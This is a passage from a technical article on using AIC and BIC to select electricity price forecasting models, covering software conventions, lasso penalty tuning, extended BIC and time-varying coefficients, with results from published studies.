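The last term depends only on $n$, so some programs leave it out. In *AIC calculations*, Hyndman (2023) fitted the same regression to the same 100 observations with two R functions and got an AIC of 275.63 from `lm()` and −8.16 from `TSLM()`. With 730 daily observations, the gap would be 2,072 points.

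Dropping constants from the log-likelihood is harmless when every model is fitted with the same software function and assumes normal errors. The constants must be kept when comparing a model with normal errors to one with a heavier-tailed distribution, because they differ between the two. AIC also requires the maximum of the likelihood, so a model fitted by minimizing absolute errors should not be scored with a normal likelihood.

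Programs also count $k$ differently. By default, statsmodels counts only the regression coefficients, and the user has to set `dk_params=1` to add the error variance. The omission cancels when two such regressions are compared, but when one is compared with a volatility model whose $k$ includes every variance parameter, the regression's AIC is 2 points too low and its BIC, for 730 days, is 6.6 points too low.

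Similar differences can arise within one program. In *Wrong calculation of information criteria?*, on the forum for the econometrics package EViews, a user reported identical log-likelihoods from two estimation routines but different AIC values, because only one routine counted the error variance as a parameter. EViews also divides AIC by the number of observations, so the 3.9-point difference in the earlier 730-day example would appear as 0.005.

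The variance estimate can matter more than the constants. AIC uses the sum of squared errors divided by $n$, but regression output usually shows that sum divided by $n$ minus the number of coefficients. Using the second estimate in the formula adds roughly one extra point of penalty per parameter. In the 730-day example, this would turn model B's lead of 3.9 into a lead of about 8 for model A.

The lasso tool in scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, follows another convention. According to scikit-learn's *LassoLarsIC* documentation page, it estimates the noise variance once, from a least-squares regression on all the inputs, unless the user supplies a value. This estimate requires more observations than coefficients, so a LEAR model with 247 inputs can be handled this way with 730 days of data but not with 180. The resulting AIC and BIC values can be used to choose among lasso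 penalties, but not to compare the lasso with an ARX model from another package, where each model has its own variance estimate. scikit-learn's *Lasso model selection via information criteria* gives a formula for removing the constants that some of the statistical literature omits. Results can also depend on the software version, since scikit-learn's release notes record a fix after which the tool "now correctly computes AIC and BIC".

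Published formulas are sometimes wrong. *A Sparse Linear Model and Significance Test for Individual Consumption Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a study of household electricity use, gives AIC as $2k-\ln L$, next to a correct formula for BIC. Omitting the factor of 2 on the log-likelihood has the same effect as doubling the penalty to 4 per parameter. In the 730-day example, the printed formula would select model A instead of model B. The misprint doesn't seem to have affected the study's results, since an appendix uses a correct formula for regressions and the gaps between the reported AIC and BIC values are consistent with a penalty of 2.

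### Days or hours?

If each hour of the day has its own regression, two years of data give 730 observations and the BIC penalty is 6.59 per parameter. If one regression covers all hours, the data have 17,520 rows and the penalty is 9.77. This difference can change which model has the lower BIC. Suppose that one model has 20 coefficients for all hours together and another has 20 for each hour, 480 in all. To have the lower BIC, the larger model must reduce −2 times the log-likelihood by more than 3,033 if the forecaster counts days and by more than 4,495 if the forecaster counts hours. The statistics package Stata lets the user set the number of observations used in BIC.

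The 24 errors of a day aren't independent, since news that arrives after the forecast affects most of them at once. Suppose that any two of them have a correlation of 0.6. The average of the 24 errors is then only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{24}{1+23\times0.6}\approx1.6$$

independent errors. For a coefficient that affects all hours equally, such as that of the daily gas price, two years contain the equivalent of about 1,180 independent observations.

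BIC's large-sample argument holds whether the sample size is counted in days or hours, because the two penalties differ by $\ln 24=3.18$ per parameter at any sample length. Choosing between them amounts to choosing a prior. Counting in days corresponds to prior knowledge equivalent to about one day of prices, and counting in hours corresponds to even less. Days are the more natural unit because new information arrives with each auction.

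Correlation between errors distorts the comparison more through the likelihood than through the observation count. A regression on all 17,520 rows normally treats the errors as independent, so it counts much of the same evidence many times. With independent errors, an irrelevant input that has one value per day would improve the fit by 1 point on average, but with a correlation of 0.6 the average improvement is 14.8. AIC would accept such an input about 71% of the time, and BIC about 42% of the time with $n=17{,}520$. Switching to $n=730$ lowers BIC's penalty, so BIC would accept the input more often, about 50% of the time. The forecaster therefore has to correct the likelihood as well as the count.

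### Separate equations and joint models

A joint model describes the day's 24 prices together, including the correlation of their errors. Let $\hat\sigma_h^2$ be the residual variance for hour $h$ and $\hat\Sigma$ the 24-by-24 covariance matrix of the residuals. Apart from a constant that is the same for both, the values of $-2\ln\hat L$ are

$$\text{separate: } n\sum_{h=1}^{24}\ln\hat\sigma_h^2,\qquad \text{joint: } n\ln\det\hat\Sigma,$$

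where $n$ is the number of days. The joint value minus the separate one is $n\ln\det\hat R$, where $\hat R$ is the correlation matrix of the residuals. This is zero if the hours are uncorrelated and negative otherwise. With two hours and a correlation of 0.6 it is −326 for 730 days. With 24 hours and the same correlation between every pair, it is about −13,400.

The penalty for the joint model's 276 extra correlations is 552 points in AIC and 1,820 in BIC. Even after these penalties, the joint model can score more than 11,000 points better on either criterion while giving exactly the same 24 price forecasts. The correlations don't improve the forecast for any single hour, because none of the day's other prices is known in time. They do matter to a battery operator who earns the difference between two prices. If each price's forecast error has a standard deviation of €10, the error in the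 difference has a standard deviation of €8.90 when the correlation is 0.6 and €14.10 when it is zero.

To compare the two approaches fairly when the whole day matters, the forecaster also needs a covariance matrix for the separate equations. The forecaster collects their residuals for the same days, calculates $\hat\Sigma$ with division by $n$, and uses $n\ln\det\hat\Sigma$ for both approaches. The parameter count then includes all the coefficients plus 300 variances and covariances. Estimating the 24 equations separately already maximizes the joint likelihood if their inputs are identical. If the inputs differ, joint estimation may fit better, so this calculation may slightly understate how well the equations can fit.

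When only the individual hourly forecasts matter, it is enough to add up the 24 AIC values if each coefficient belongs to a single hour. Each AIC value estimates the expected log score for its hour, and expected values add even when the hours are correlated. BIC values can't be added this way because BIC approximates the probability of all the prices together, which depends on their correlation.

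A much better joint fit does not necessarily lead to better hourly forecasts. Grivas and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Uniejewski and others that compared univariate and multivariate price models, both estimated by lasso. The multivariate models had no statistically significant advantage in forecasting.

### A checklist

- Put every likelihood on the price scale, or use one transformation with the same constants for all models.
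- Fix the list of days before estimating anything. Allow for the longest lag, and leave out any day on which a candidate lacks an input.
- Recalculate AIC and BIC from the full log-likelihood, and count the error variance in $k$.
- Use the number of days as $n$ in BIC, and don't treat the hours of a day as independent in the likelihood.
- Include the correlation between hours for all the models or for none.
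- Fit one simple model with each program or routine involved. If the AIC values differ, find out why before comparing anything else.

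## How well do the criteria choose inputs for regression models?

AIC and BIC are easiest to justify for linear regression, where the likelihood has a regular peak and the parameters are easy to count. The main difficulty is the number of candidates, because a forecaster who chooses freely among hundreds of inputs will find some that fit past prices by luck. This risk is smaller when comparing only seven lag lengths.

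### Lags and stepwise selection

The simplest choice is how many daily lags to include. The forecaster fits autoregressions with one lag, two lags and so on, over the same days, and keeps the one with the lowest AIC or BIC. This suits series in which older values matter steadily less, but electricity prices have a weekly cycle. Suppose only the prices one, two and seven days earlier matter. Going from two lags to seven adds five coefficients, only one of them useful. With 730 days of data, this raises the penalty by 10 points in AIC and 33 in BIC, so the model with the lowest BIC may well have only two lags. Including the set of lags 1, 2 and 7 as a separate candidate is better.

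Other inputs have no natural order, and twenty candidates form about a million subsets, so forecasters often use stepwise regression instead of trying them all. Forward selection starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit. Backward elimination starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the least useful. Either can stop according to AIC, BIC or a significance test, and these rules differ only in their thresholds. For one extra coefficient, AIC requires −2 times the log-likelihood to fall by more than 2, which corresponds to a p-value below about 0.16. A 5% test requires a fall of 3.8, and BIC with a year of daily data requires 5.9.

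All three thresholds are too low for a search over many candidate inputs. The best of 100 useless, uncorrelated inputs typically improves the fit by about 7.3, which exceeds all of them.

*Automated Variable Selection and Shrinkage for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Uniejewski, Nowotarski and Weron, 2016) compares stepwise selection with three methods that shrink coefficients: the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, which makes them smaller but keeps every input. The elastic net combines this penalty with the lasso's.

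Uniejewski and colleagues used data from Nord Pool, the UK and an unnamed market from a 2014 forecasting competition. Every day, they re-estimated a regression for each hour's log price on the latest 365 days of data. The regressions had 107 candidate inputs, or 96 for the UK, where the inputs were only past prices and calendar variables. The test periods lasted 623 days for the competition market and 728 days for the other two. The errors below are mean absolute errors as a percentage of each week's average price.

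| Method | Competition market | Nord Pool | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 14.71 | 11.14 | 9.77 |
| Best of nine small hand-built models | 10.63 | 8.21 | 8.10 |
| All inputs, least squares | 10.91 | 10.13 | 9.72 |
| Backward elimination | 10.45 | 9.42 | 9.25 |
| Forward selection | 9.88 | 8.13 | 8.56 |
| Ridge regression | 9.78 | 8.97 | 8.24 |
| Lasso | 9.48 | 8.42 | 8.13 |
| Elastic net, 75% lasso | 9.48 | 8.06 | 8.12 |

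In the UK, using all the inputs without shrinkage was hardly better than the naive forecast. Forward selection beat backward elimination in every market, but it also used a stricter threshold (a 5% significance level for adding an input, against 10% for removing one), so the direction of the search may not fully explain the difference. The elastic net was the best or nearly the best method in every market. Its lead over the best small model was large only in the competition market, though that small model was picked from nine after the results were known.

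A single well-chosen input could matter as much as the selection method. Adding the last price of the previous day to one of the small models cut its Nord Pool error from 9.69 to 8.67.

This comparison doesn't test AIC or BIC directly. The stepwise methods used significance tests. For the others, Uniejewski and colleagues tried 34 penalties on 91 days of later prices and kept the best one for the whole test. They expected updating the penalty every day to work better, and cited a study in which Ziel did this with BIC, choosing among 50 penalties for each hour of each day.

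### How LEAR sets its penalty

The LEAR model also updates its penalty daily, but with AIC. For each delivery hour, Lago and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Start with a penalty $\lambda$ so large that all 247 coefficients are zero.
2. Lower $\lambda$ gradually. Inputs enter the model one at a time, and some leave again. An algorithm called least-angle regression computes this whole path of solutions quickly.
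3. Calculate AIC along the path.
4. Keep the $\lambda$ with the lowest AIC.
5. Estimate the model again with that $\lambda$, using coordinate descent, an algorithm that adjusts one coefficient at a time until the changes become negligible.

For a lasso with noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$, AIC is, apart from a constant,

$$\text{AIC}(\lambda)=\frac{\text{RSS}(\lambda)}{\hat\sigma^2}+2k(\lambda),$$

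where RSS is the sum of squared errors and $k(\lambda)$ is the number of nonzero coefficients.

For the lasso with a given $\lambda$ and normal errors, the number of nonzero coefficients is an unbiased estimate of the effective number of parameters, a measure of how freely the model adapts to the data. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani proved this in 2007. Searching through all 247 inputs makes the model fit the sample more closely, but the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, and the two effects balance on average. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso subtracts the same amount from the size of every least-squares coefficient and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. With a reduction of 0.10, coefficients of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 become 0.40, 0.10 and 0. Forward selection searches without this shrinkage, so counting only its nonzero coefficients would understate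 the effective number of parameters. Picking the best $\lambda$ for the lasso also adds a little search that the count leaves out.

Lago and colleagues compared this hybrid procedure with cross-validation, which splits the sample into parts and predicts each part from the others. The hybrid was about as accurate as cross-validation with coordinate descent and needed roughly a tenth of the computation. Forecasts were less accurate when least-angle regression also produced the final estimates, whether AIC or cross-validation set the penalty. In theory both algorithms minimise the same function, so the difference presumably comes from numerical details. Lago and colleagues mention that coordinate descent does better particularly on short calibration windows.

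### More inputs than days

LEAR averages forecasts from four calibration windows of eight weeks (56 days), twelve weeks (84 days), three years and four years. The two short windows have far fewer days than the model's 247 inputs. The lasso still works, and keeps at most about as many inputs as there are days. AIC is harder to calculate because the usual estimate of the noise variance requires more days than inputs.

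Estimating the variance separately for each model on the path doesn't help. AIC then contains $n\ln(\text{RSS}/n)$, which falls without limit as the fit approaches perfection, so the criterion favours the least restricted model. The penalty is too weak even before the fit gets that close. Fitting 50 useless inputs to 56 days by least squares would lower this term by more than 120 points on average, while the AIC penalty rises by only 100.

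Using the variance of the prices errs in the other direction. If the inputs explain 90% of that variance, it is ten times the noise variance, and AIC in effect penalizes each input by 20 points instead of 2. Estimating the noise variance from a longer window is the most sensible of these options, provided prices were about as volatile over that window as they are now.

Even when the noise variance is known, AIC for a regression estimates the error on new prices that come with the same input values as in the sample, but tomorrow's demand, wind and past prices will form a new combination. With 30 coefficients estimated by least squares from 56 days, estimation error adds about 54% to the expected squared error at the old input values and about 120% at new values drawn from the same normal distribution as the old ones. With the same 30 coefficients and 1,456 days, both figures are about 2%.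 For short windows, cross-validation is a useful check on the penalty that AIC selects, since it tests the model on days whose inputs weren't used to fit it.

### AIC with 562 candidates

Grivas and colleagues tested AIC tuning on a much longer list of inputs. For each hour, the candidates were the 168 hourly prices of the previous seven days, forecasts of demand and of renewable output for the delivery day and the seven days before it (192 values each), four fuel and carbon prices, and six weekday markers. In total, there were 562 candidates for the 731-day window described earlier. The study covered six price areas over the four test years.

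Its most interesting competitor to the lasso is boosting with multiple testing, a form of forward selection with a very strict threshold. At each step it tests every remaining input alongside those already in the model and adds the most significant one. It stops when no t-statistic passes the threshold, which rises with the number of candidates. With 562 candidates the threshold is about 3.9, which corresponds to a penalty of about 15 points per input. Least squares then estimates the coefficients without shrinkage.

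The table shows each method's rMAE, its mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the price from a week earlier. Both the lasso and the elastic net used penalties chosen with AIC.

| Price area | Lasso | Elastic net | Boosting | Inputs kept (lasso / elastic net / boosting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany–Luxembourg | 0.443 | 0.426 | 0.428 | 107 / 99 / 8.1 |
| France | 0.491 | 0.470 | 0.497 | 122 / 88 / 8.2 |
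| Spain | 0.520 | 0.497 | 0.496 | 132 / 104 / 6.9 |
| Oslo area | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.502 | 131 / 105 / 4.5 |
| Finland | 0.535 | 0.537 | 0.528 | 115 / 134 / 7.7 |
| Stockholm area | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.554 | 107 / 130 / 6.9 |
| *Mean rMAE* | *0.514* | *0.501* | *0.501* | |

Grivas and colleagues used the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether the average difference between two forecasts' errors was larger than chance would explain. In Germany and Spain, boosting and the elastic net did not differ significantly, and both beat the lasso at the 5% level. In France, the elastic net beat both other methods at the 5% level, and the lasso beat boosting at the 10% level.

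The Nordic results favoured boosting. In the Oslo area, boosting beat the elastic net, which beat the lasso, all at the 5% level. In Finland, boosting beat the elastic net at the 5% level and the lasso at the 10% level. In the Stockholm area, boosting tied with the lasso and beat the elastic net only at the 10% level. The lasso beat the elastic net in Finland and the Stockholm area, but the elastic net did better in the other four markets.

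Averaging the 24 hourly forecasts into one daily price slightly improved boosting's results. Its mean rMAE was 0.408, compared with 0.417 for the elastic net and 0.424 for the lasso, and it came first in every area except France.

Boosting was also much faster. In the German area, one daily recalibration took 50 to 115 seconds with the lasso and two or three seconds with boosting. Over the four-year test, that adds up to roughly one or two days of computing for the lasso and about an hour for boosting.

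These results suggest that AIC's penalty is too light for a list this long. If 562 useless, uncorrelated inputs were each tested separately against AIC's threshold, about 88 would pass. Real inputs are correlated and the lasso doesn't test them one by one, so it may keep a different number. Still, the AIC-tuned lasso kept about 100 more inputs than boosting did, and its mean rMAE was 2.6% higher. Shrinkage probably kept this loss of accuracy small by limiting the harm that each unnecessary input could do.

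The two methods differ in more than their penalties. Grivas and colleagues also tried an older testing method whose thresholds are at least as strict but which admits all passing inputs at once. Prices in neighbouring hours are so similar that many of them passed together. The method kept 257 to 305 inputs, and its mean rMAE was 0.691. Boosting avoids this because it tests each input again after adding a similar one. FarmSelect, also in the study, separates out the movements that the inputs share before applying an AIC-tuned lasso. It kept about as many inputs as the ordinary lasso, yet its mean rMAE was 0.689.

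A controlled test of AIC would keep the lasso and change only the criterion that sets its penalty. Grivas and colleagues didn't include a lasso tuned by BIC, so we can't tell from their results whether a heavier penalty would have improved the lasso.

### Tuning the lasso by BIC

*Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (Uniejewski, 2024) compares two tuning methods, BIC and seven-fold cross-validation, but does not include AIC. The study covers Germany and Spain, with a small and a large model for each market, a 728-day window and five years of test days up to the end of 2021. The table gives root mean square errors in euros per megawatt-hour. The least-squares figures are calculated from the percentage differences that Uniejewski reports.

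| Estimation | Germany, 17 inputs | Germany, 277 inputs | Spain, 16 inputs | Spain, 229 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no selection | 13.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Lasso, cross-validation | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Lasso, BIC | 15.2 | 17.7 | 10.6 | 12.6 |

With 277 inputs in Germany, the BIC-tuned lasso's error was 40% higher than that of a regression that used every input. The pattern was similar for the other nine penalties in the study. BIC beat cross-validation only for ridge regression and a closely related penalty in some of the small models, and in those cases the results were almost identical to least squares.

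This seems to contradict the success of boosting, which penalizes each input more than BIC does. The likely explanation is that $\lambda$ in a lasso determines both which inputs stay and how much the remaining coefficients shrink. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated, that they and the noise all have a standard deviation of 1, and that the forecaster has 731 days of data. Each coefficient then has a standard error of about 0.037. To exclude useless inputs whose coefficients reach three standard errors by chance, the lasso has to shrink every coefficient by 0.11, so a true effect of 0.50 becomes 0.39 on average. Boosting can exclude the same inputs without shrinking the 0.50.

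Some of Uniejewski's other results fit this explanation. The adaptive lasso and a method called SCAD shrink large coefficients less than the ordinary lasso does. With BIC and 277 inputs, their German errors were about 15, compared with 17.7 for the ordinary lasso. Both did much better with cross-validation, at about 12.2, so excessive shrinkage may be only part of the problem. Knowing how many inputs each method kept would help to settle this, but Uniejewski doesn't report it.

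BIC tuning can work in other applications. *Electricity Price Forecasting II* (Weron, 2025), a lecture on forecasting methods, reports trading results from a 2021 study that used the lasso to combine many price forecasts into a range of likely prices. BIC gave higher profits than cross-validation under four of five trading rules, by at most 3%. The inputs in that study were already price forecasts, so the task was quite different from choosing among hundreds of past prices and weather-dependent variables.

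For a lasso with hundreds of raw inputs, the evidence favours AIC or cross-validation over BIC. Lago and colleagues found AIC and cross-validation about equally accurate, and Uniejewski found BIC much worse than cross-validation. None of these studies compared all three on the same data, so we can only infer that AIC beats BIC, but the large gap between BIC and cross-validation supports that inference.

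### Extended BIC

BIC treats all models as equally probable beforehand. With 562 candidates there are 562 models with one input and more than 200 quadrillion with eight. Giving each model the same probability therefore makes eight inputs, as a group, vastly more probable than one before anyone looks at the data. Chen and Chen proposed a correction in 2008:

$$\text{EBIC}=-2\ln\hat L+k\ln n+2\gamma\ln\binom{p}{k}.$$

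Here $p$ is the number of candidate inputs, $k$ is the number in the model, and $\binom{p}{k}$ is the number of models of that size. The forecaster sets $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ordinary BIC and 1 gives every model size about the same total probability.

With 731 days and 562 candidate inputs, ordinary BIC adds a penalty of 6.6 points for each input. Extended BIC with $\gamma=1$ adds 19.3 points for the first input and 15.1 for the eighth. The penalty falls because the number of possible models grows by a smaller factor with each added input. The penalty for the eighth input is almost the same as the threshold in boosting with multiple testing, which comes from a different argument about false discoveries. This agreement is some reassurance that a penalty of about 15 points is reasonable for finding the true inputs in a list of this length.

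Chen and Chen's theory also gives a rough idea of when the correction matters. Ordinary BIC can still identify the true inputs in large samples if the number of candidates grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. With two years of data, a small ARX model with 17 candidates has fewer than $\sqrt n$.

None of the price studies above tests extended BIC. Using it to set the penalty of a lasso would probably make the shrinkage problem worse, since it would choose an even larger $\lambda$ than BIC. A forecaster could instead use it to decide which inputs to keep and then re-estimate their coefficients by least squares. Whether that would forecast better than AIC is unclear, because extended BIC may reject many inputs with small but real effects.

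### Inputs for the spread of prices

Some recent models select inputs for the whole distribution of the price. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga, 2026) applies lasso selection to Spanish prices from 2020 to 2024, with a 730-day window. The largest of its five specifications gave the best probabilistic forecasts, particularly for very high and very low prices. In that specification, demand, renewable output and other variables affect four parameters, which describe the centre, spread, asymmetry and tails of the distribution. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) models the joint distribution of German day-ahead prices. It applies a lasso-type penalty to each distribution parameter and updates the estimates as new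 prices arrive.

Such models make the selection problem larger, since 50 inputs become 200 candidate coefficients if each input can affect four parameters. They also give AIC and BIC an advantage over cross-validation on absolute errors, because an input that predicts only how volatile tomorrow's price will be can improve AIC and BIC without reducing those errors. Cross-validation can also favor such an input if it scores the whole predicted distribution.

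## Why do the criteria mislead when coefficients drift or break?

AIC and BIC measure how well a model would do if tomorrow's price came from the same process as the prices in the calibration window. If the effect of wind or gas on the price has changed since the window began, a model can fit the window well and still forecast badly, and neither criterion has a term that accounts for the change.

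### A break thirty days ago

Take a regression with a single input that equals +1 on calm days and −1 on windy ones. The price is on a transformed scale, and the unexplained noise has a variance of 0.25. The input's coefficient is 0.8 for the first 700 days of a 730-day window and 0.4 for the last 30. Apart from estimation noise, least squares gives the weighted average of the two:

$$\frac{700\times0.8+30\times0.4}{730}\approx0.784 .$$

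This estimate is off by 0.016 on the first 700 days and by 0.384 on the last 30, so the mean squared coefficient error inside the window is 0.0063. The coefficient is still 0.4 tomorrow, so the squared coefficient error will be 0.147, about 23 times as large. The expected squared error of the price is about 0.256 inside the window and 0.397 tomorrow.

A penalty on the number of parameters can't correct this, because the calculation doesn't depend on the order of the days. If the 30 unusual days had come at the start of the window, the estimate, the likelihood, AIC and BIC would be the same, but tomorrow's squared coefficient error would be only 0.0003.

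The break also makes the input look far more useful than it now is. Including it lowers AIC over the window by about 890 points, but with the pooled coefficient it lowers the expected squared error for the next day only from 0.41 to 0.40. If the true coefficient had fallen below about 0.39, the forecaster would do better without the input.

Changes this large do happen. In Gandhi and Burger's German data, the effect of an extra gigawatt of wind and solar power doubled within a year.

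### Coefficients that drift

A time-varying parameter model lets the estimate follow such changes. Its state-space form has one equation for the price and one for the coefficient, which is the unobserved "state":

$$p_t=x_t\beta_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \beta_t=\beta_{t-1}+\eta_t .$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the daily step $\eta_t$ has variance $q$. If $q$ is zero, this is an ordinary regression.

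The Kalman filter estimates the coefficient one day at a time. Let $b_t$ be the estimate before the price of day $t$ is known, and $P_t$ its variance.

1. Forecast the price as $x_tb_t$. The variance of the forecast error is $F_t=x_t^2P_t+\sigma^2$.
2. When the price arrives, calculate the error $v_t=p_t-x_tb_t$.
3. Move the estimate by a fraction of the error: $b_{t+1}=b_t+K_tv_t$, where $K_t=P_tx_t/F_t$.
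4. Update the variance: $P_{t+1}=(1-K_tx_t)P_t+q$. The new price makes the estimate more certain, and the possible step before the next day makes it less certain.

The size of $q$ determines how fast the model adapts. In the break example, if the daily steps have a standard deviation of 0.01, the filter closes about 2% of the gap each day, so the estimate is still around 0.62 thirty days after the break. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the filter closes 9.5% a day and the estimate reaches 0.42 in the same time. Faster adaptation also makes the estimate noisier. When the coefficient is constant, the slower filter is about as precise as a regression on the latest 100 days, and the faster one is about as precise as a regression on the latest 20.

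Choosing $q$ therefore amounts to choosing a window length. Values of $q$ can be compared by their likelihoods because each is scored on the same 730 days.

### Smoothed fit and one-step predictions

Software usually reports two sets of coefficients for such a model. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) distinguishes smoothing, which estimates each day's state from the whole series, from forecasting, which uses only earlier observations. A smoothed coefficient for day 690 of the example depends partly on the prices of days 701 to 730, so the smoothed path starts to fall before the break.

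The smoothed fit is therefore a poor basis for AIC. Suppose the true coefficient is constant, but the forecaster lets it drift with daily steps of 0.05. The smoothed residual variance falls by about 7.5%. Over 730 days, this appears to improve AIC by more than 50 points, while the penalty for the extra variance parameter is only 2. But the model's one-step forecasts have a squared error about 5% higher than with a constant coefficient.

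The filter's likelihood doesn't reward this overfitting. It is built from the one-step forecasts:

$$-2\ln L=\sum_t\left(\ln 2\pi F_t+\frac{v_t^2}{F_t}\right).$$

In the same case, the drifting model scores roughly 30 points worse than the constant one. The state-space guide notes that the Kalman filter gives this likelihood exactly for linear models with normal errors. If each hour has its own model, one step is one auction, so the sum scores real day-ahead forecasts, except that the forecaster estimated $\sigma^2$ and $q$ from the whole window, including later days. The sum also gives the oldest forecasts as much weight as the newest.

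### Six parameters or 3,650?

A model with five drifting coefficients usually has a parameter count of six in AIC (five step variances and the noise variance). But its fitted path contains five coefficients for each of 730 days, or 3,650 values.

The filter's likelihood depends only on the variances, so the natural parameter count is six. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood because it averages over all the paths the coefficients might have taken, and they call the AIC based on it marginal AIC. Conditional AIC instead uses the likelihood of the prices given the smoothed path, and its penalty has to account for how flexible that path is.

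*Smoothing parameter and model selection for general smooth models* (2015) describes one such measure for models with normal errors, the sum of $\partial\hat y_i/\partial y_i$ over all observations. Each term is how much a fitted value moves per unit increase in its own observation. In an ordinary regression, the sum equals the number of coefficients. For one drifting coefficient in the example, the sum is about 7 with daily steps of 0.01 and about 37 with steps of 0.05. Five coefficients with the smaller steps have roughly 36 effective parameters, far more than 6 and far fewer than 3,650.

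Conditional AIC estimates how well the model would predict new prices on the same days, with the same path of coefficients, so it suits a study of how the effect of wind changed in the past. Marginal AIC is a better match for a forecaster, who needs the price on a day whose coefficient is still unknown.

The standard derivation of marginal AIC fails when the true step variance is zero, because a variance can't be negative and zero is therefore at the edge of its permitted range. In the simplest problems of this kind, the estimate is exactly zero in about half of all samples, and including the variance then doesn't improve the fit. The average gain in fit from chance is therefore about 0.5 points instead of the usual 1, so a penalty of 2 is too heavy. Greven and Kneib showed in 2010 that marginal AIC favours models without random effects, which include these drifting coefficients. They also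 found that the common form of conditional AIC has the opposite bias, because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated variances. It can accept any random effect whose estimated variance isn't exactly zero.

Newer versions of conditional AIC are meant to correct this. *A unifying theory for the evaluation of conditional Akaike information* (2024) tested a new estimator in simulations. It led to rejection of the simpler model somewhat more often than marginal AIC did, but part of the correction remained difficult to evaluate when a variance was truly zero. Weak variation is hard to detect in any case. *A note on conditional Akaike information for Poisson regression with random effects* (2008) simulated 500 data sets with small random effects, and the comparison using conditional AIC still favoured the model without random effects in 395 of them.

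Estimating the effective number of parameters can also add enough noise to make model selection worse. *Multivariate Continuous-Time Autoregressive Moving Average Processes for Astronomical Multiband Time Series* (2026) compared AICc with a criterion that replaces the parameter count with such an estimate. The typical estimates were reasonable, but they varied widely and some were negative. Using them reduced the share of simulations in which the correct model order was chosen from 83% to 67%. For drifting price coefficients, the filter's likelihood with a plain count of variances is probably the safer choice, as long as the forecaster remembers that this approach tends to favour constant coefficients.

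### Starting values

The filter also needs a first estimate of each coefficient and a variance for that estimate. Forecasters who know nothing about the coefficients often use a "diffuse" start, with a very large variance such as one million. This choice hardly affects later forecasts, but it changes the likelihood. Raising the starting variance from one million to ten million adds about 2.3 points to AIC for each coefficient, or 11.5 for five. The AIC of an ordinary regression has no matching term.

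One remedy is to run the constant model through the same filter, with the same start and every $q$ set to zero. The arbitrary terms then cancel, and the two models differ by five parameters. Another remedy is to estimate the five starting values too. The drifting model then has 11 parameters and the constant one 6, so the difference is again five. If a program uses an exact diffuse likelihood, which leaves out the first few days, the other model's likelihood has to leave them out too.

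### Does drift help with electricity prices?

Evidence from Germany suggests that letting coefficients drift improves forecasts a little. *Sparse time-varying parameter VECMs with an application to modeling electricity prices* (Hauzenberger, Pfarrhofer and Rossini, 2024) forecasts hourly prices for 540 days from July 2018 to December 2019, using a rolling 365-day window. Its main models are vector error correction models, which model changes in several prices jointly and pull the prices back towards long-run relations. Each coefficient follows a random walk, with a prior that pushes unnecessary drift towards zero.

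The table compares versions with drifting coefficients to versions with constant ones. Each figure is a version's root mean square error divided by €8.55, the error of a regression on two days of past prices.

| Model | Drifting | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction, constant error variance | 0.966 | 0.994 |
| Error correction, changing variance, normal errors | 0.962 | 0.968 |
| Error correction, changing variance, heavy tails | 0.959 | 0.969 |
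| Joint regression in price levels, changing variance | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Separate autoregressions, seven days of past prices | not tested | 0.916 |

Letting the coefficients drift lowered the error by 0.1% to 2.8%. The gain was largest where the error variance was constant, perhaps because drifting coefficients then absorb some of the changes in volatility. The model with the lowest overall error had constant coefficients and a longer list of past prices. Models with drifting coefficients had the lowest error only at 2 p.m., 3 p.m. and for the average of the night hours. For forecasts of the whole price distribution, a model with drifting coefficients was the most accurate overall, slightly better than the seven-day autoregression.

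Hauzenberger and colleagues didn't test drifting coefficients in the separate autoregressions, so drift might improve even the best model. A one-year rolling window already lets a regression with constant coefficients adapt to gradual change, but the test ended before the energy crisis, and drift might have helped more in 2022.

### What an estimated break date costs

If the market changed suddenly, for example because a large plant closed, a forecaster can fit one set of coefficients before the break and another after it. AIC can compare this regression with one that has no break, because both are fitted to the same days. If the forecaster estimated the break date from the prices, the date needs a larger penalty than an ordinary parameter.

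*Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) derives a penalty of 6 for the break date if the regression line jumps there. The penalty for an ordinary parameter is 2, twice the sum of an average log-likelihood gain of 0.5 in the sample and an average loss of 0.5 on new data.

The log-likelihood of a break date is jagged, because moving the date by one day transfers a whole noisy observation from one regime to the other. Near the true date it resembles a random walk that tends downwards on both sides. In large samples with a small break, the highest point on each side exceeds the value at the true date by 1 on average, and the higher of the two exceeds it by 1.5. Using the wrong date also loses 1.5 on average on new data. The total is 3, or 6 on AIC's scale, which doubles the log-likelihood.

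If the line changes slope at the break but doesn't jump, the penalty stays at 2. For example, a gas coefficient might be constant until some date and then begin to rise steadily. Despite the abrupt change in slope, the log-likelihood is smooth enough for the usual theory to apply.

The penalty of 6 applies to breaks that are small compared with the noise. *Information criteria for detecting change-points in the Cox proportional hazards model* (2022) explains that the penalty would be different for a break whose size stays fixed as the sample grows. It argues that small breaks are the relevant case, because an obvious break can be identified from the fit alone.

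In the example, allowing for the break improves the fit by about 18 points, not counting any gain from chance. The AIC penalty is 2 for the second coefficient and 6 for the break date, so AIC would normally be lower for the model with the break. The same arithmetic suggests that, on average, this would first happen roughly a week after the change. For BIC, whose penalty for the two parameters is 13.2, it would take roughly two weeks. The improvement in fit must be much larger when twenty coefficients change, because the AIC penalty is then 46.

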